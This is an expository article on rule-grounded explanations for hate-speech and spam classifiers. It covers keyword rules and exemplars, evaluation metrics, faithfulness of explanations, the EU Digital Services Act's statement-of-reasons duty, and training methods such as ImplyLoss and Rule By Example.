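# Rule-grounded explanations for neural text classifiers

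## What it means to trace a prediction to a rule

A rule-grounded explanation justifies a text classifier's decision with a rule that a person can read and check, and with labelled example texts that show what the rule means. A text classifier is a model that assigns texts to classes such as "spam" and "not spam". Most of the research concerns content moderation, especially of hate speech, because platforms restrict huge numbers of texts and owe the writers a reason.

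Suppose someone posts "I hate working with women, they ruin every team" on a forum. A classifier flags the post and the platform takes it down. The platform could show the author a score, say 0.91 out of 1. It could show a rule that the post must contain "women" and either "hate" or "loathe" to be flagged. Or it could show an older post, "I loathe women at work, nothing gets done", which a moderator had already judged a violation. The author can only accept or doubt the score, but can check the rule against the post in a few seconds. With the older post, the author can at least dispute the comparison.

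### From a text to a score

Most neural classifiers reach the score in two stages. An encoder, the part of the network that reads the text, turns the post into an embedding, which is a list of usually several hundred numbers. Training places the embeddings of similar texts close together. Further layers then turn the embedding into one number per class. *Learning from Rules Generalizing Labeled Exemplars* (Awasthi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) uses a typical arrangement, in which the embedding passes through several layers and a function called softmax converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1. Softmax raises e to the power of each number, then divides each result by the total of the results. If "flag" comes out at 1.8 and "do not flag" at −0.5, the probability of "flag" is e^1.8 / (e^1.8 + e^−0.5), or about 0.91.

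Neither the embedding nor the score is a reason for the prediction. Nobody assigned a meaning to the 212th number in the embedding. Training set it to whatever value helped, in combination with the others, to separate the classes. The score measures only how strongly the network predicts "flag", so a death threat, a slur and the post about women could all score 0.91.

### Rules, exemplars and neighbours

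*Rule By Example* (Clarke, Hall and colleagues, 2023) defines a rule as a function that "fires" on a text if and only if the text meets all of the rule's conditions. The rule about "hate", "loathe" and "women" is the paper's example. A rule can be a keyword test, a blocklist or a regular expression (a pattern for matching strings of characters), but not another neural network, because people could not read it. A rule proposes a label, here "flag", only when it fires, so a rule that does not fire is not proposing "do not flag". Several rules may fire on the same post, or none.

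A rule's cover set is every text in a collection on which the rule fires, rightly or wrongly. An exemplar is a labelled text on which the rule fires correctly and which the rule's author keeps with the rule. For example, "I loathe women at work, nothing gets done" could be an exemplar. A keyword rule is easy to read, but the keywords alone don't make its purpose clear. A reader who sees only "hate" plus "women" cannot tell whether the platform objects to contempt for women or to heated talk about women in general, and the exemplar shows which is meant.

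Exemplars also allow a comparison that needs no shared keywords. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the denominator divides out their lengths. The value runs from −1 to 1. If embeddings had only two numbers, the flagged post might be at (0.8, 0.6) and the exemplar at (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A post about bicycle repair at (0.6, −0.8) would have a similarity of 0 to the flagged post. The stored text with the highest similarity is the flagged post's nearest neighbour. However, this similarity depends on how the encoder represents the texts, so two neighbours may share a topic or style rather than contempt.

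### What rules get wrong on their own

Clarke and colleagues note that many moderation products still run on blocklists, key phrases and regular expressions because people can understand and change these rules.

Ordinary variation in language causes the rule to make mistakes. It misses "Females wreck every team they join", which expresses the same contempt as the flagged post, and fires on "I hate how often women get interrupted in meetings", which is a complaint on women's behalf. If the rule matches letters rather than whole words, it will even fire on "whatever women prefer", because "whatever" contains h-a-t-e. A rule writer can patch each of these cases, but the patches also have exceptions. The cover set is too small for a strict rule and too large for a broad one, and most rules both miss some texts they should cover and include some they shouldn't.

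Precision is the share of flagged texts that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that get flagged. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either is low. Clarke and colleagues report all three, plus accuracy (the share of all texts labelled correctly), for rules used without a neural network. They used three collections: HateXplain, a hate-speech benchmark; Jigsaw, made of Wikipedia comments; and the Contextual Abuse Dataset (CAD), made of Reddit entries. One ruleset was a generic list of 2,957 slurs and other harmful words and phrases. They generated the others from the words that a collection's annotators had marked as reasons for their labels.

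| Texts | Rules | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | from its annotators | 0.609 | 0.983 | 0.752 | 0.615 |
| HateXplain | generic list | 0.755 | 0.687 | 0.719 | 0.682 |
| Jigsaw | generic list | 0.164 | 0.361 | 0.226 | 0.972 |
| CAD | from its annotators | 0.110 | 0.842 | 0.194 | 0.325 |
| CAD | generic list | 0.586 | 0.193 | 0.290 | 0.909 |

The Jigsaw test set has 712 hateful comments among roughly 64,000. The rules caught about 257 of them (a recall of 0.361) but also flagged some 1,300 comments that did not count as hateful (a precision of 0.164). A few of those may be nasty in other ways, since Clarke and colleagues counted only the label "identity hate". Accuracy is almost uninformative when violations are rare. The rules scored 97.2%, but a program that never flags anything would score about 98.9%.

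F1 can also overstate how well a ruleset performs. The annotator-derived rules reach an F1 of 0.752 on HateXplain, but more than half of that test set is hateful, and Clarke and colleagues report that a model that labelled every text as hateful got about 0.75. On CAD, the generic list misses four out of five violations, while the annotator-derived rules flag too many texts, about three quarters of the total.

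A network trained on labelled examples does much better than the rules on the hard collections. Clarke and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used encoder, as an ordinary classifier, and it reached an F1 of 0.563 on Jigsaw, compared with 0.226 for the rules. So a platform cannot get both readable reasons and decent detection from rules alone, and rule-grounding is meant to provide both.

### A short history

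Pairing rules with exemplars began as a way to get training data with less hand labelling. Awasthi and colleagues observed that people usually write labelling rules after looking at a text. Someone reads "I highly recommend this modest priced cellular phone", labels it positive, and generalises to a rule that any text containing "highly recommend" is positive. The rule then labels many more texts, but it wrongly labels as positive one whose writer would highly recommend a phone "if it weren't for their poor service". They kept the original text attached to the rule so that a network could learn when the rule applies.

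Three years later, Clarke and colleagues at the University of Michigan and Microsoft trained a pair of encoders on rules and exemplars, and used the term "rule-grounding" for tracing a flag back to those rules and exemplars. They fault the 2020 method for offering no way to interpret a prediction after training. That seems a little harsh, since the rules that the earlier system still accepts for a given text help determine its label, and one could in principle list them. But Awasthi and colleagues used the rules this way to improve accuracy, and it was Clarke and colleagues who introduced the idea of showing a person the rule and exemplar as the reason for a flag.

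### Convincing reasons and true ones

The person whose post was flagged now sees the rule and the older post side by side. This explanation involves at least three claims: that the rule fires on the flagged post, that the older post resembles it, and that at least one of these facts contributed to the flag. Anyone can check the first claim by reading, and can more or less check the second the same way. The third is about what happened inside the network, so reading the explanation can't settle it.

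Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard terms. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its prediction. An explanation can have either without the other. Suppose the network has only learned that posts mentioning women tended to be hateful in its training data, so that "I enjoy working with women" would also score 0.9. The explanation "this post expresses contempt for women" would then be plausible, and even correct as a judgement of the post, but it would be wrong about why the network flagged it. The post's author would appeal on the wrong point. Worse, the people running the system would not know that it was about to flag many harmless posts.

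Jacovi and Goldberg consider an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful possibly the worst case when a decision carries legal weight. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. They also argue that people cannot rate faithfulness by looking at explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

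Better decisions by a system's users do not prove that its explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights don't show how the model reached any prediction.

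The problem persists in newer models that explain themselves in fluent prose. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that research on large language models overemphasises plausibility, and suggests that training on human feedback may itself make explanations less faithful. The November 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, since researchers can measure it only through indirect tests that rest on different assumptions.

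Perfect faithfulness is probably too much to expect. An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of what the network computed, so the explanation and the network will always disagree on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks or kinds of text, instead of looking for a single counterexample to reject it.

Explanations also differ in when they are produced. In a keyword filter, the rule that fires is the decision, so the explanation is built in. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that runs after the prediction, such as a second model that writes a sentence about why the first one flagged a post. Built-in explanations are more likely to be faithful, but Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting the "built-in" label without checking it. Researchers once treated attention weights, the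 numbers that govern how much a network draws on each word, as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on that.

Rule-grounding falls between explanations that are part of the decision and explanations produced after it. Clarke and colleagues train their encoders on the exemplars, so the exemplars shape the decision. But the search for fired rules and nearest exemplars that produces the explanation starts only after the network has marked a text as positive. The term "grounding" is not evidence that the explanation reflects how the network decided, so how faithful it is needs to be tested.

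### Who needs the reason, and what the law requires

Readers want different things from these explanations. Someone whose post is flagged wants to know what to change or how to object. A moderator who reviews the flag has to decide whether the post breaks the platform's policy, and a good precedent may help with that even if it played no part in the network's score. Rule writers, however, need the trace to be faithful. Clarke and colleagues expect them to narrow broad rules and add exemplars in response to what the traces show, and an unfaithful trace would lead them to change a rule that was not at fault.

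For authors in the European Union, a reason is a legal entitlement. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, in the text that the Council of the EU (2022) published, obliges any service that hosts users' content to give affected users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes or demotes their content, cuts off their payments, or suspends their service or account, on the ground that the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The statement must contain at least:

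- the kind of restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration;
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision, including, where relevant, whether it followed a notice or the service's own investigation;
- where applicable, the use of automated means in detecting the content or deciding on it;
- for allegedly illegal content, the legal ground and an explanation of why the content falls under it;
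- for a breach of terms, the contractual ground and an explanation of why the content is incompatible with it;
- the ways to seek redress, such as an internal complaint, an out-of-court dispute body or a court.

All this has to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances", and it has to let the user actually use those ways to seek redress. The duty does not apply if the service has no contact details for the user, if the content is deceptive high-volume commercial material, or if the service is acting on an order from an authority.

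A score of 0.91 does not meet this standard. A rule comes closer, but it is not yet a contractual ground, because the forum's terms do not forbid using "hate" and "women" in the same post. They presumably forbid contempt for people because of their sex, so someone has to tie each rule to a clause of the terms before it can serve as a ground. An exemplar could help explain why the clause applies, although Article 17 does not require examples.

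It is harder to say whether the law requires faithfulness. Article 17 refers to "the facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision", which seems to require the real reasons, not merely good ones. If a network flags a post and the system looks up a matching rule afterwards, it is unclear whether the platform relied on that rule. The article does not mention the inner workings of models, and a court might well accept the words of the post as the fact relied on.

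On 5 July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Danny Mekić, a legal academic whose profile X had restricted without telling him. This was the first ruling on such "shadow banning" and the duty to state reasons known to Leerssen (*The DSA's first shadow banning case*, 2024). According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court found that X had breached Article 17 because its first two replies were too vague to reveal the exact reasons. The German civil-rights organisation GFF goes further in a complaint about Instagram, arguing that a statement of reasons must name the aspect of the content that the platform objects to. A fired rule that points to particular words would fit this interpretation well, though it comes from a campaign group and not a court.

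Generating such reasons automatically is appealing because platforms make so many decisions. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held about 3.8 billion statements of reasons from a 180-day period in 2026, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. The most common violation recorded was "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", from which an author learns almost nothing. The Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million challenged decisions in two years.

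Article 20 requires online platforms, except micro and small enterprises, to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. So a human reviewer will eventually have to judge the post against the rule, and needs to see the post to do it. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles such disputes out of court, says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of account-suspension cases, platforms were unable or unwilling to hand over the content needed for an independent review.

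## Writing the rules and choosing their exemplars

People usually write a rule by generalising from a single labelled text. In one task, Awasthi and colleagues sorted questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a location, a number or a description. After labelling "How do you throw a housewarming party?" as a description question, the rule writer generalised it to any question in which "how" or "what" comes just before "does", "do", "to" or "can". The original question stays with the rule as its exemplar.

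At this point the rule is only a guess about other texts. "What do pandas eat?" also fits the pattern, but it asks for a thing, not a description. So the rule writer runs the rule on a collection, reads the texts it matches, and then narrows, widens or drops it. The rule writer doesn't need to be a programmer. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers used a page where they could search for a keyword, read the comments that contained it, and either add the word to their rules or try another.

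### Measuring and revising a rule

Suppose moderators have labelled 1,000 forum posts and found 50 of them hateful. A rule that looks for "hate" and "women" fires on 40 posts, of which 10 are hateful. Its precision is 10/40, or 25%, and its recall is 10/50, or 20%.

The rule writer reads the 30 false alarms and finds many like "I hate how people treat women here" and "I hate it when people talk over women". After the writer adds an exception for "hate how" and "hate it when", the rule fires on only 16 posts, 8 of them hateful. The exception removes 22 false alarms but also loses two hateful posts, perhaps ones like "I hate how women ruin every team". The writer then widens the rule to accept "loathe" as well as "hate", and "females" as well as "women". It now fires on 25 posts, 15 of them hateful.

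| Version of the rule | Fires on | Hateful | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 10 | 25% | 20% | 0.22 |
| Narrowed | 16 | 8 | 50% | 16% | 0.24 |
| Narrowed, then widened | 25 | 15 | 60% | 30% | 0.40 |

These figures are rough. With 8 hateful posts out of 16, a 95% confidence interval for the precision runs from about 25% to 75%. The figures probably also overstate how well the rule works, because the writer chose the exceptions after reading these same posts. Testing on new labelled posts would be fairer.

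Measuring precision takes much less reading than measuring recall. Someone has to read only the 40 posts the first version flags to find its precision, but all 1,000 posts to find its recall. Lai and colleagues, who judge rules mainly by precision and coverage, point out that moderators often have no labelled comments. Coverage is the share of all texts on which a rule fires (4% for the first version), and a computer can count it without labels. Lai and colleagues paid their crowdworkers a bonus based on correct flags minus false ones. By that measure the three versions score −20, 0 and 5. This formula gives false and correct flags equal weight, which will be wrong for many platforms.

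How much precision a rule needs depends on what happens when it fires. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) warns that moderators who remove every post with a suspicious keyword will remove some unfairly and drive their authors away. The Reddit tool it describes instead checks a draft against the moderators' rules before the author can submit it. A false alarm means the author has to do some rewording, so a rule with 60% precision might be tolerable there but unacceptable for suspending accounts.

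People seem to find it harder to narrow a set of rules than to widen it. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, asked 37 people with no programming experience to build personal filters for YouTube comments. Each rule could have several "include" conditions, all of which had to hold, and "exclude" conditions for exceptions. Recall kept rising over 15 minutes, but precision fell for the first five minutes and then stayed flat. Participants tended to add new categories of unwanted comment rather than tighten their existing rules, and many found tightening more demanding. When the same people wrote instructions for a language model, recall was 23 percentage points higher and precision was about the same.

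Some faults are also hard to fix by narrowing the rule. The system showed participants which phrase had triggered each removal, so they could usually see why a rule had misfired, but they couldn't always fix it. One participant wanted to remove personal attacks against an organisation, so they made one list of attacking phrases and another of organisations. The rule removed any comment that contained something from both lists, whoever the attack was aimed at. Keyword rules worked best for people who wanted to avoid one particular topic, such as news of a bombing.

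Lai and colleagues narrowed rules differently. Their system reports a comment only if it contains the keyword and a neural classifier also predicts that it is toxic. This makes even "you" a useful rule on Wikipedia comments, because the classifier is good at separating personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word. However, a keyword like "you" explains almost nothing about why a comment was flagged.

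### Measuring a whole ruleset

Rules that look fine one at a time can clash or duplicate each other. Bajpai, Maheshwari and colleagues (2024), in *FAIR*, define the conflict between two rules as the percentage of texts to which they assign different labels, and the agreement as the percentage to which they assign the same label. Awasthi and colleagues report conflict for a whole ruleset, as the share of covered texts on which at least two rules disagree. Their three text-classification tasks came out very differently:

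| Task | Rules | Texts covered | Precision | Covered texts in conflict | Average cover set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types | 68 | 95% | 63.8% | 22.5% | 124 |
| SMS spam | 73 | 40% | 97.3% | 0.6% | 31 |
| YouTube spam | 10 | 87% | 78.6% | 30.2% | 258 |

The 68 question rules took 90 minutes to write, or about 80 seconds each, and they cover 4,637 unlabelled questions. This is a very fast way to get labels, but more than a third of them are wrong. The SMS rules match more specific phrases, such as "guaranteed gift" for spam and "can't talk" for ordinary messages. They are rarely wrong, but three messages in five match none of them. When Awasthi and colleagues classified the test data using only the rules' votes, without a neural network, the question rules labelled 60.9% of questions correctly. The SMS rules reached an F1 of only 0.484 despite their high precision, presumably because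 so much spam matched no rule.

Conflicts between rules are a useful warning because a computer can count them without hand-labeled texts. If one rule labels a question "number" and another labels it "description", at least one is wrong. Rulesets for hate speech usually lack this warning. All the rules that Clarke and colleagues used propose "flag", so they can never contradict each other, and someone has to label the texts to find their mistakes.

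Duplication is a milder problem. Bajpai and colleagues describe an earlier program that selected "how", "how many" and "many" as three separate rules for questions about numbers. Every question with "how many" contains "how", so the longer rule adds no coverage. They therefore score the ruleset as a whole. The simpler of their two formulas is:

score = w × (average precision) + (1 − w) × (coverage) + γ × (share of texts without conflict)

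The weights w and γ set how much each part counts. The program starts with the best single rule and keeps adding whichever rule raises the score most, until it reaches a fixed number of rules. The main version scores pairs of rules instead, which gives it better theoretical guarantees. It keeps "how" and drops the other two. That may well be right for producing training labels, but "how" would be a poor rule to show a person, since it also fires on the question about the housewarming party.

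### Where the phrases come from

Hand-written rules at least express something a person meant, but they are slow to write in bulk. Clarke and colleagues used two quicker sources. One was the generic list. Each of its 2,957 entries became a rule that fires if the entry appears in the text.

The other source was the words that annotators had highlighted. For HateXplain, Clarke and colleagues extracted every run of one, two or three words from the highlights and grouped these phrases by the population that the text targeted. They then took the top phrases from each of 25 groups, 100 per group by default, and got 670 distinct rules. The total is far below 2,500, probably because many groups shared phrases or had fewer than 100. The same procedure on CAD produced 2,712 rules.

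The CAD rules are close to useless on their own. Their precision is 0.110, barely above the roughly 0.097 that a program would get by flagging everything, and their recall is 0.842, compared with 1 for that program. The generic list is more selective on the same data, catching about 83 of the 428 hateful entries with about 58 false alarms.

This result is surprising because the highlights came from people who had read these kinds of texts closely. The reason is probably that a highlight marks what mattered in one text, and a single word taken from it loses the context. The procedure also doesn't check how often a phrase occurs in harmless texts. Running each rule on the labelled training texts and dropping the imprecise ones, as in the worked example, could probably have removed many of the worst rules.

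### Rules that a program writes

In *Automatic Rule Induction for Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning*, Pryzant, Yang and colleagues (2022) derive rules from a small model. In the simplest version, they train a linear classifier on the words and two-word phrases present in each labelled text, which gives each word or phrase a weight for each class. They take the largest weights, usually 16 or 32, and turn each into a rule that proposes the class if the word or phrase is present. For SMS spam, the rules included "txt", "claim" and "ringtone" for spam, and "ok" and a smiley face for ordinary messages.

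Two filters then stop the rules from firing where they are likely to be wrong. The first withdraws a random half of the wrong labels that the rules assign to the training texts. The second compares a new text's embedding with those of all training texts in the rule's class, and blocks the rule if the highest cosine similarity is below 0.8. Labelled texts thus limit where a rule can fire, much as exemplars could, but they belong to the whole class rather than to a particular rule.

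Some rules induced in this way are easy to read and others are not, so Clarke and colleagues are only partly right to object that people cannot read them because they come from machine-learning models. Anyone can read "if the message contains 'ringtone', propose spam", whatever produced it. Pryzant and colleagues also induced rules from small decision trees, some of which use word features with the component common to most texts subtracted. One such tree checks whether the adjusted value for "won" is above −0.02, and they concede that these rules are harder to interpret. Using readable rules seems to lower performance only slightly, since the system trained with the least readable rules scored only about half a point higher on average than the one with single-phrase rules.

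A more serious problem is that an induced rule can be readable and still make no sense. In a task of classifying how two things in a sentence are related, one rule predicted "member of a collection" whenever the sentence contained a comma. One of the SMS rules treats a full stop as evidence that a message is not spam. These are real correlations in a small sample, but nobody would accept them as reasons. A person can read 16 rules in a minute or two and delete the ones that make no sense.

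The quality of induced rules also varies between tasks. On news headlines, the single-phrase rules fired on about 3% of the test texts and reached an F1 of 0.97 on those. On the task with the comma rule, they fired on 10% and reached an F1 of only 0.48.

### Choosing the exemplar

Clarke and colleagues chose exemplars with very little human effort. For each rule, they randomly picked one training text on which the rule fired correctly. No two rules could share an exemplar, a condition meant to restrain overly broad rules. On HateXplain, this left 377 rules from the generic list and 577 of the 670 highlight-based ones. The dropped rules presumably never fired correctly on the training texts or had no unused text left.

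However, a firing counts as correct if the text has the right label, even if the rule missed the reason for that label. "I hate Mondays, and women are vermin" contains "hate" and "women" and is hateful, but not because of the word "hate". An exemplar chosen at random can easily be such a text. In one explanation that Clarke and colleagues print, the flagged text is "What a little b****" and the exemplar is "Nope, today is tuna b****". That exemplar would not help someone who wanted to know what the platform objects to.

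A central exemplar would be a typical one. A program could average the embeddings of all the texts on which the rule fires correctly and pick the text closest to the average. If the rule catches two different kinds of abuse, the average may fall between them, so it would be better to cluster the texts first and take one from each cluster. Clarke and colleagues mention clustering as a way to select exemplars but did not try it. Awasthi and colleagues assume that a rule makes no mistakes on texts sufficiently close to its exemplar, which gives some support to central exemplars because they have more of the correct firings nearby.

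A borderline exemplar shows where the rule stops applying. "I hate how women always need help with the code" is worded much like a complaint on women's behalf, so a moderator learns more from it than from an obvious insult. But its nearest neighbours will include many harmless posts, and moderators may disagree on its label.

For matching by similarity, a central exemplar therefore seems safer, and a borderline one could go into the notes that moderators read. This is a judgement, since Clarke and colleagues leave the effect of exemplar quality to future work and mostly used a single random exemplar per rule in their experiments. A person who reads five texts on which a rule fired correctly and picks the clearest would avoid the worst exemplars with little effort.

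### Bias, borrowed rules and gaps

The most harmful bad rules treat the name of a group as evidence of hatred against it. Clarke and colleagues list a rule that fires on any text containing both "so" and "gay". It caught the hostile text "Why do they put so many gay people on the damn show", but it would also fire on "I'm so glad my gay son feels welcome here". Highlighted words easily lead to such rules because annotators who mark the hateful part of a text often mark the target's name too.

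Members of the group are the people most likely to use these words in harmless posts, so a ruleset meant to protect them may silence them instead. Clarke and colleagues warn of this "erasure", and add that a neural network trained on the rules could correct the bias or amplify it. A rule's overall precision can hide the problem. If 90 of a rule's 100 firings are correct and the other 10 are all on posts by gay users about their own lives, its precision is 90%, but it is still a bad rule. To detect this, someone has to read the false alarms and check who wrote the posts.

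Rules can also fail when applied to another collection. Lai and colleagues found that "fuck" is a good sign of a toxic comment on Wikipedia but a worse one on Reddit, where people also swear in a friendly or neutral way. Some of their crowdworkers saw a list of the words the classifier relied on most, and on Reddit this seems to have led them to choose common but imprecise words. Because a rule's precision depends on the collection, a platform that borrows a ruleset should measure its precision again on the platform's own data.

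Pryzant and colleagues tested borrowed rules by swapping the rulesets for SMS spam and YouTube spam. The full system's scores fell from 95.7 to 95.3 on SMS and from 95.0 to 93.7 on YouTube, and they conclude that the rules transfer to some degree. But the system also contained a neural network trained on the target dataset, which could learn to ignore unsuitable rules, so the small drop is weak evidence of how well the rules would work alone.

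Finally, some texts match no rule. Karamanolakis, Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Leaving No Valuable Knowledge Behind*, counted them in six datasets, including the three in the table above. On average, 40% of the examples matched no rule and 66% matched fewer than two. The share that matched no rule ranged from zero in a set of census records to 86% in a task on restaurant queries, where the rules label individual words. If a classifier flags a text that no rule covers, the platform can at most show the author a similar exemplar. Broader rules would cover some of these texts, but the CAD ruleset shows how badly broad rules can perform. It is usually better to read a sample of the hateful texts that the rules missed and write the next rule from one of them, using that text as its exemplar.

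## Training a classifier on rules and exemplars

The most obvious way to train on a ruleset is to let the rules label a large collection of texts by majority vote and train a network on those labels. However, the network also learns the rules' mistakes. When Awasthi and colleagues tried this with their error-prone question rules, a classifier trained on 68 hand-labelled questions got 72.9% of the test questions right, and adding thousands of rule-labelled questions lowered this by 1.4 points.

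ImplyLoss estimates how much to trust each rule on each text. Rule By Example, by Clarke and colleagues, trains encoders to place hateful texts close to the exemplars of the rules that match them. Both are now early examples of the approach, and later systems are more accurate than ImplyLoss.

### How ImplyLoss decides when to trust a rule

The rule that labels "how do" and "what do" questions as descriptions correctly labels the question about the housewarming party but mislabels "What do pandas eat?". ImplyLoss represents whether a rule is correct with a hidden variable r for each pair of a rule and a text it fires on. The variable is 1 if the rule labels the text correctly and 0 if the rule has overgeneralised. It is hidden because nobody has recorded its value for most texts, so a network has to estimate it.

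The system puts two networks on top of a shared encoder. The classifier network turns a text's embedding into a probability for each label. The rule network takes the same embedding plus a code for one rule, and outputs P(r), the probability that the rule is right about that text. For questions and SMS messages, Awasthi and colleagues kept a pretrained ELMo encoder unchanged and trained only the two networks, each with two hidden layers of 512 units.

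Training minimises the sum of three terms. One is the usual term for classifiers, −log P(correct label), added up over the hand-labelled texts.

Another term trains the rule network on the same hand-labelled texts. The target for r is 1 on a rule's own exemplar and 0 on a labelled text where the rule fires but proposes the wrong label. If the rule proposes the right label for a text that is not its exemplar, the term pushes r towards 1 only gently, because losing a few correct firings can be worthwhile if it removes nearby mistakes.

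The remaining term covers the unlabelled texts, which are the great majority, and gives the method its name. If a rule is right about a text, the text must have the label that the rule proposes. The networks violate this implication to the extent that they consider the rule right and its label wrong at the same time. Treating the two as independent, the probability of that combination is P(r) × (1 − P(label)), where P(label) is the classifier's probability for the rule's label. For each unlabelled text and each rule that fires on it, training adds the penalty

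−γ × log(1 − P(r)(1 − P(label)))

where γ sets the weight of the term and the logarithm is natural.

Suppose the classifier gives "What do pandas eat?" a probability of only 0.2 of being a description question. If the rule network assigns the description rule a high probability, P(r) = 0.9, the logarithm is log(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = log 0.28 = −1.27. If it assigns the rule a low probability, P(r) = 0.1, the logarithm is log(1 − 0.1 × 0.8) = log 0.92 = −0.08. So with γ = 1, the penalty is 1.27 when P(r) is high and only 0.08 when it is low.

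Training can reduce the penalty of 1.27 by raising P(label) or lowering P(r), and at these values it pushes on both about equally. The hand-labelled texts help determine which of the two changes. At P(r) = 0.1, the push on the classifier is about 30 times weaker than at these values, so a rule with such a low P(r) has almost no effect on what the classifier learns.

Predicting r = 0 for every rule on every text would bring this penalty to zero, but it would raise the loss on the exemplars, where r should be 1. Conflicts between rules need no separate treatment. If two rules assign different labels to the same text, the classifier cannot give both labels a high probability, so the penalty lowers the predicted r for at least one of the rules.

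### Adding the rules' votes

When a new text comes in, ImplyLoss collects the rules that fire on it and keeps those with P(r) above 0.5. It then gives each label y the score

score(y) = P(y) + average vote of the accepted rules for y

The vote of rule r for label y is P(r) if r assigns y, and 1 − P(r) if r assigns another label. The prediction is the label with the highest score.

Suppose the classifier gives the panda question a probability of 0.50 for "description" and 0.45 for "entity", the dataset's class for things. The system does not accept the description rule, which has P(r) = 0.2. Suppose also that a second rule, with P(r) = 0.9, labels "what" questions containing "eat" as "entity". The score for "entity" is then 0.45 + 0.9 = 1.35 and the score for "description" is 0.50 + 0.1 = 0.60, so the rule changes the prediction from "description" to "entity". If the system accepts no rule,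 the score is presumably just the classifier's probability.

In practice, the votes seem to matter much less than this example suggests. Awasthi and colleagues report that adding them brings only "slight gains" over the classifier alone. The classifier has already learned most of what the rules contribute by the time training ends.

### What ImplyLoss gained

Awasthi and colleagues compared ImplyLoss with a classifier trained only on the hand-labelled texts and with seven other ways of using the rules. The scores are F1 for restaurant queries and SMS spam, and accuracy for the rest.

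| Task | Hand labels only | Gain from ImplyLoss | Best gain from another method | Labels for training | Labels for validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types | 72.9 | +11.7 | +0.3 | 68 | 500 |
| Restaurant queries (words) | 73.5 | +0.8 | 0.0 | 1,842 | 4,091 |
| YouTube spam | 90.9 | +3.2 | +2.7 | 100 | 120 |
| SMS spam | 89.0 | +4.2 | +3.5 | 69 | 500 |
| Census records | 79.4 | +1.7 | +2.9 | 83 | 5,561 |

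ImplyLoss did better than training on hand labels alone in all five tasks, but its only large gain was on question classification, where the rules cover nearly every example and are often wrong. On the census records, a method that learns how much weight to give each rule-labelled example did better than ImplyLoss. When Awasthi and colleagues removed the most precise census rules, ImplyLoss outperformed that method, which fits the idea that it helps most when the rules are bad.

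The rule network was good at spotting those. Ignoring the firings it rejected raised the precision of the question rules on the test data from 64% to 98%, and precision was above 91% on all five datasets. The filter reduces coverage, since it discards many firings, especially where the rules are noisy. The gain in precision is probably the paper's most useful result for someone who wants to use rules as reasons, because a rule that fires and passes the filter is very likely to have the right label.

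Awasthi and colleagues' main new idea was to link each rule to its exemplar, but this link barely affected accuracy. In one experiment, they dropped the requirement that r be 1 on a rule's own exemplar but kept the exemplars as ordinary labelled texts. Accuracy on questions fell from 84.5 to 83.8, the restaurant and census scores fell by 0.2 points each, and the SMS score rose by 0.3. All of these changes are within the variation between runs.

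*Semi-Supervised Data Programming with Subset Selection* (2020) supports the same conclusion. Its method, SPEAR, also trains a classifier together with a model that combines the rules' labels, but doesn't record which text gave rise to which rule. The paper still reports larger gains for SPEAR than for ImplyLoss on every dataset except the restaurant queries.

The gains look less certain in a later re-run. Karamanolakis and colleagues, in *Self-Training with Weak Supervision* (2021), drew five random sets of hand-labelled texts, whereas Awasthi and colleagues had averaged over ten random starting points for the networks. In the re-run, ImplyLoss gained 9.0 points on questions, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points in its score, and lost 1.1 points on SMS spam. It gained between 1.0 and 4.7 points on the other three tasks in the table.

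Their own system, ASTRA, beat ImplyLoss on all of these tasks and on a sixth. ASTRA first trains a classifier on the hand-labelled texts and has it label the unlabelled ones. It treats these labels as coming from one more rule, weighs them against the real rules for each text, retrains the classifier on the result, and repeats. The extra rule covers texts on which no real rule fires, which the implication term of ImplyLoss can't use. ASTRA's lead was largest with few rules, reaching 12% with a tenth of the YouTube rules. Rules made little difference on SMS spam, where the same kind of self-training without any rules reached 95.1, compared with ASTRA's 95.3.

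### Does ImplyLoss leave its predictions unexplained?

The scoring formula makes ImplyLoss's predictions at least partly interpretable, so Clarke and colleagues' complaint that nobody can interpret them is too strong. For the panda question, a program could report that the description rule fired but got a trust of only 0.2, that the "eat" rule got 0.9, and that without the "eat" rule the answer would have been "description". That last statement is exactly true, since anyone can recompute the score without the rule. Awasthi and colleagues' released code can run the rule network separately from the classifier, so listing the accepted rules for a text would take little extra work.

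However, these votes explain only part of the decision. If they bring only slight gains, the classifier would have chosen the same label without them in most cases, and the formula does not explain that choice. It also does not show how the rules influenced the classifier during training. Texts that match no rule have no votes. Because P(r) is itself the output of a neural network, a user can see that the system rates a rule as reliable for a text, but not which features of the text led to that rating.

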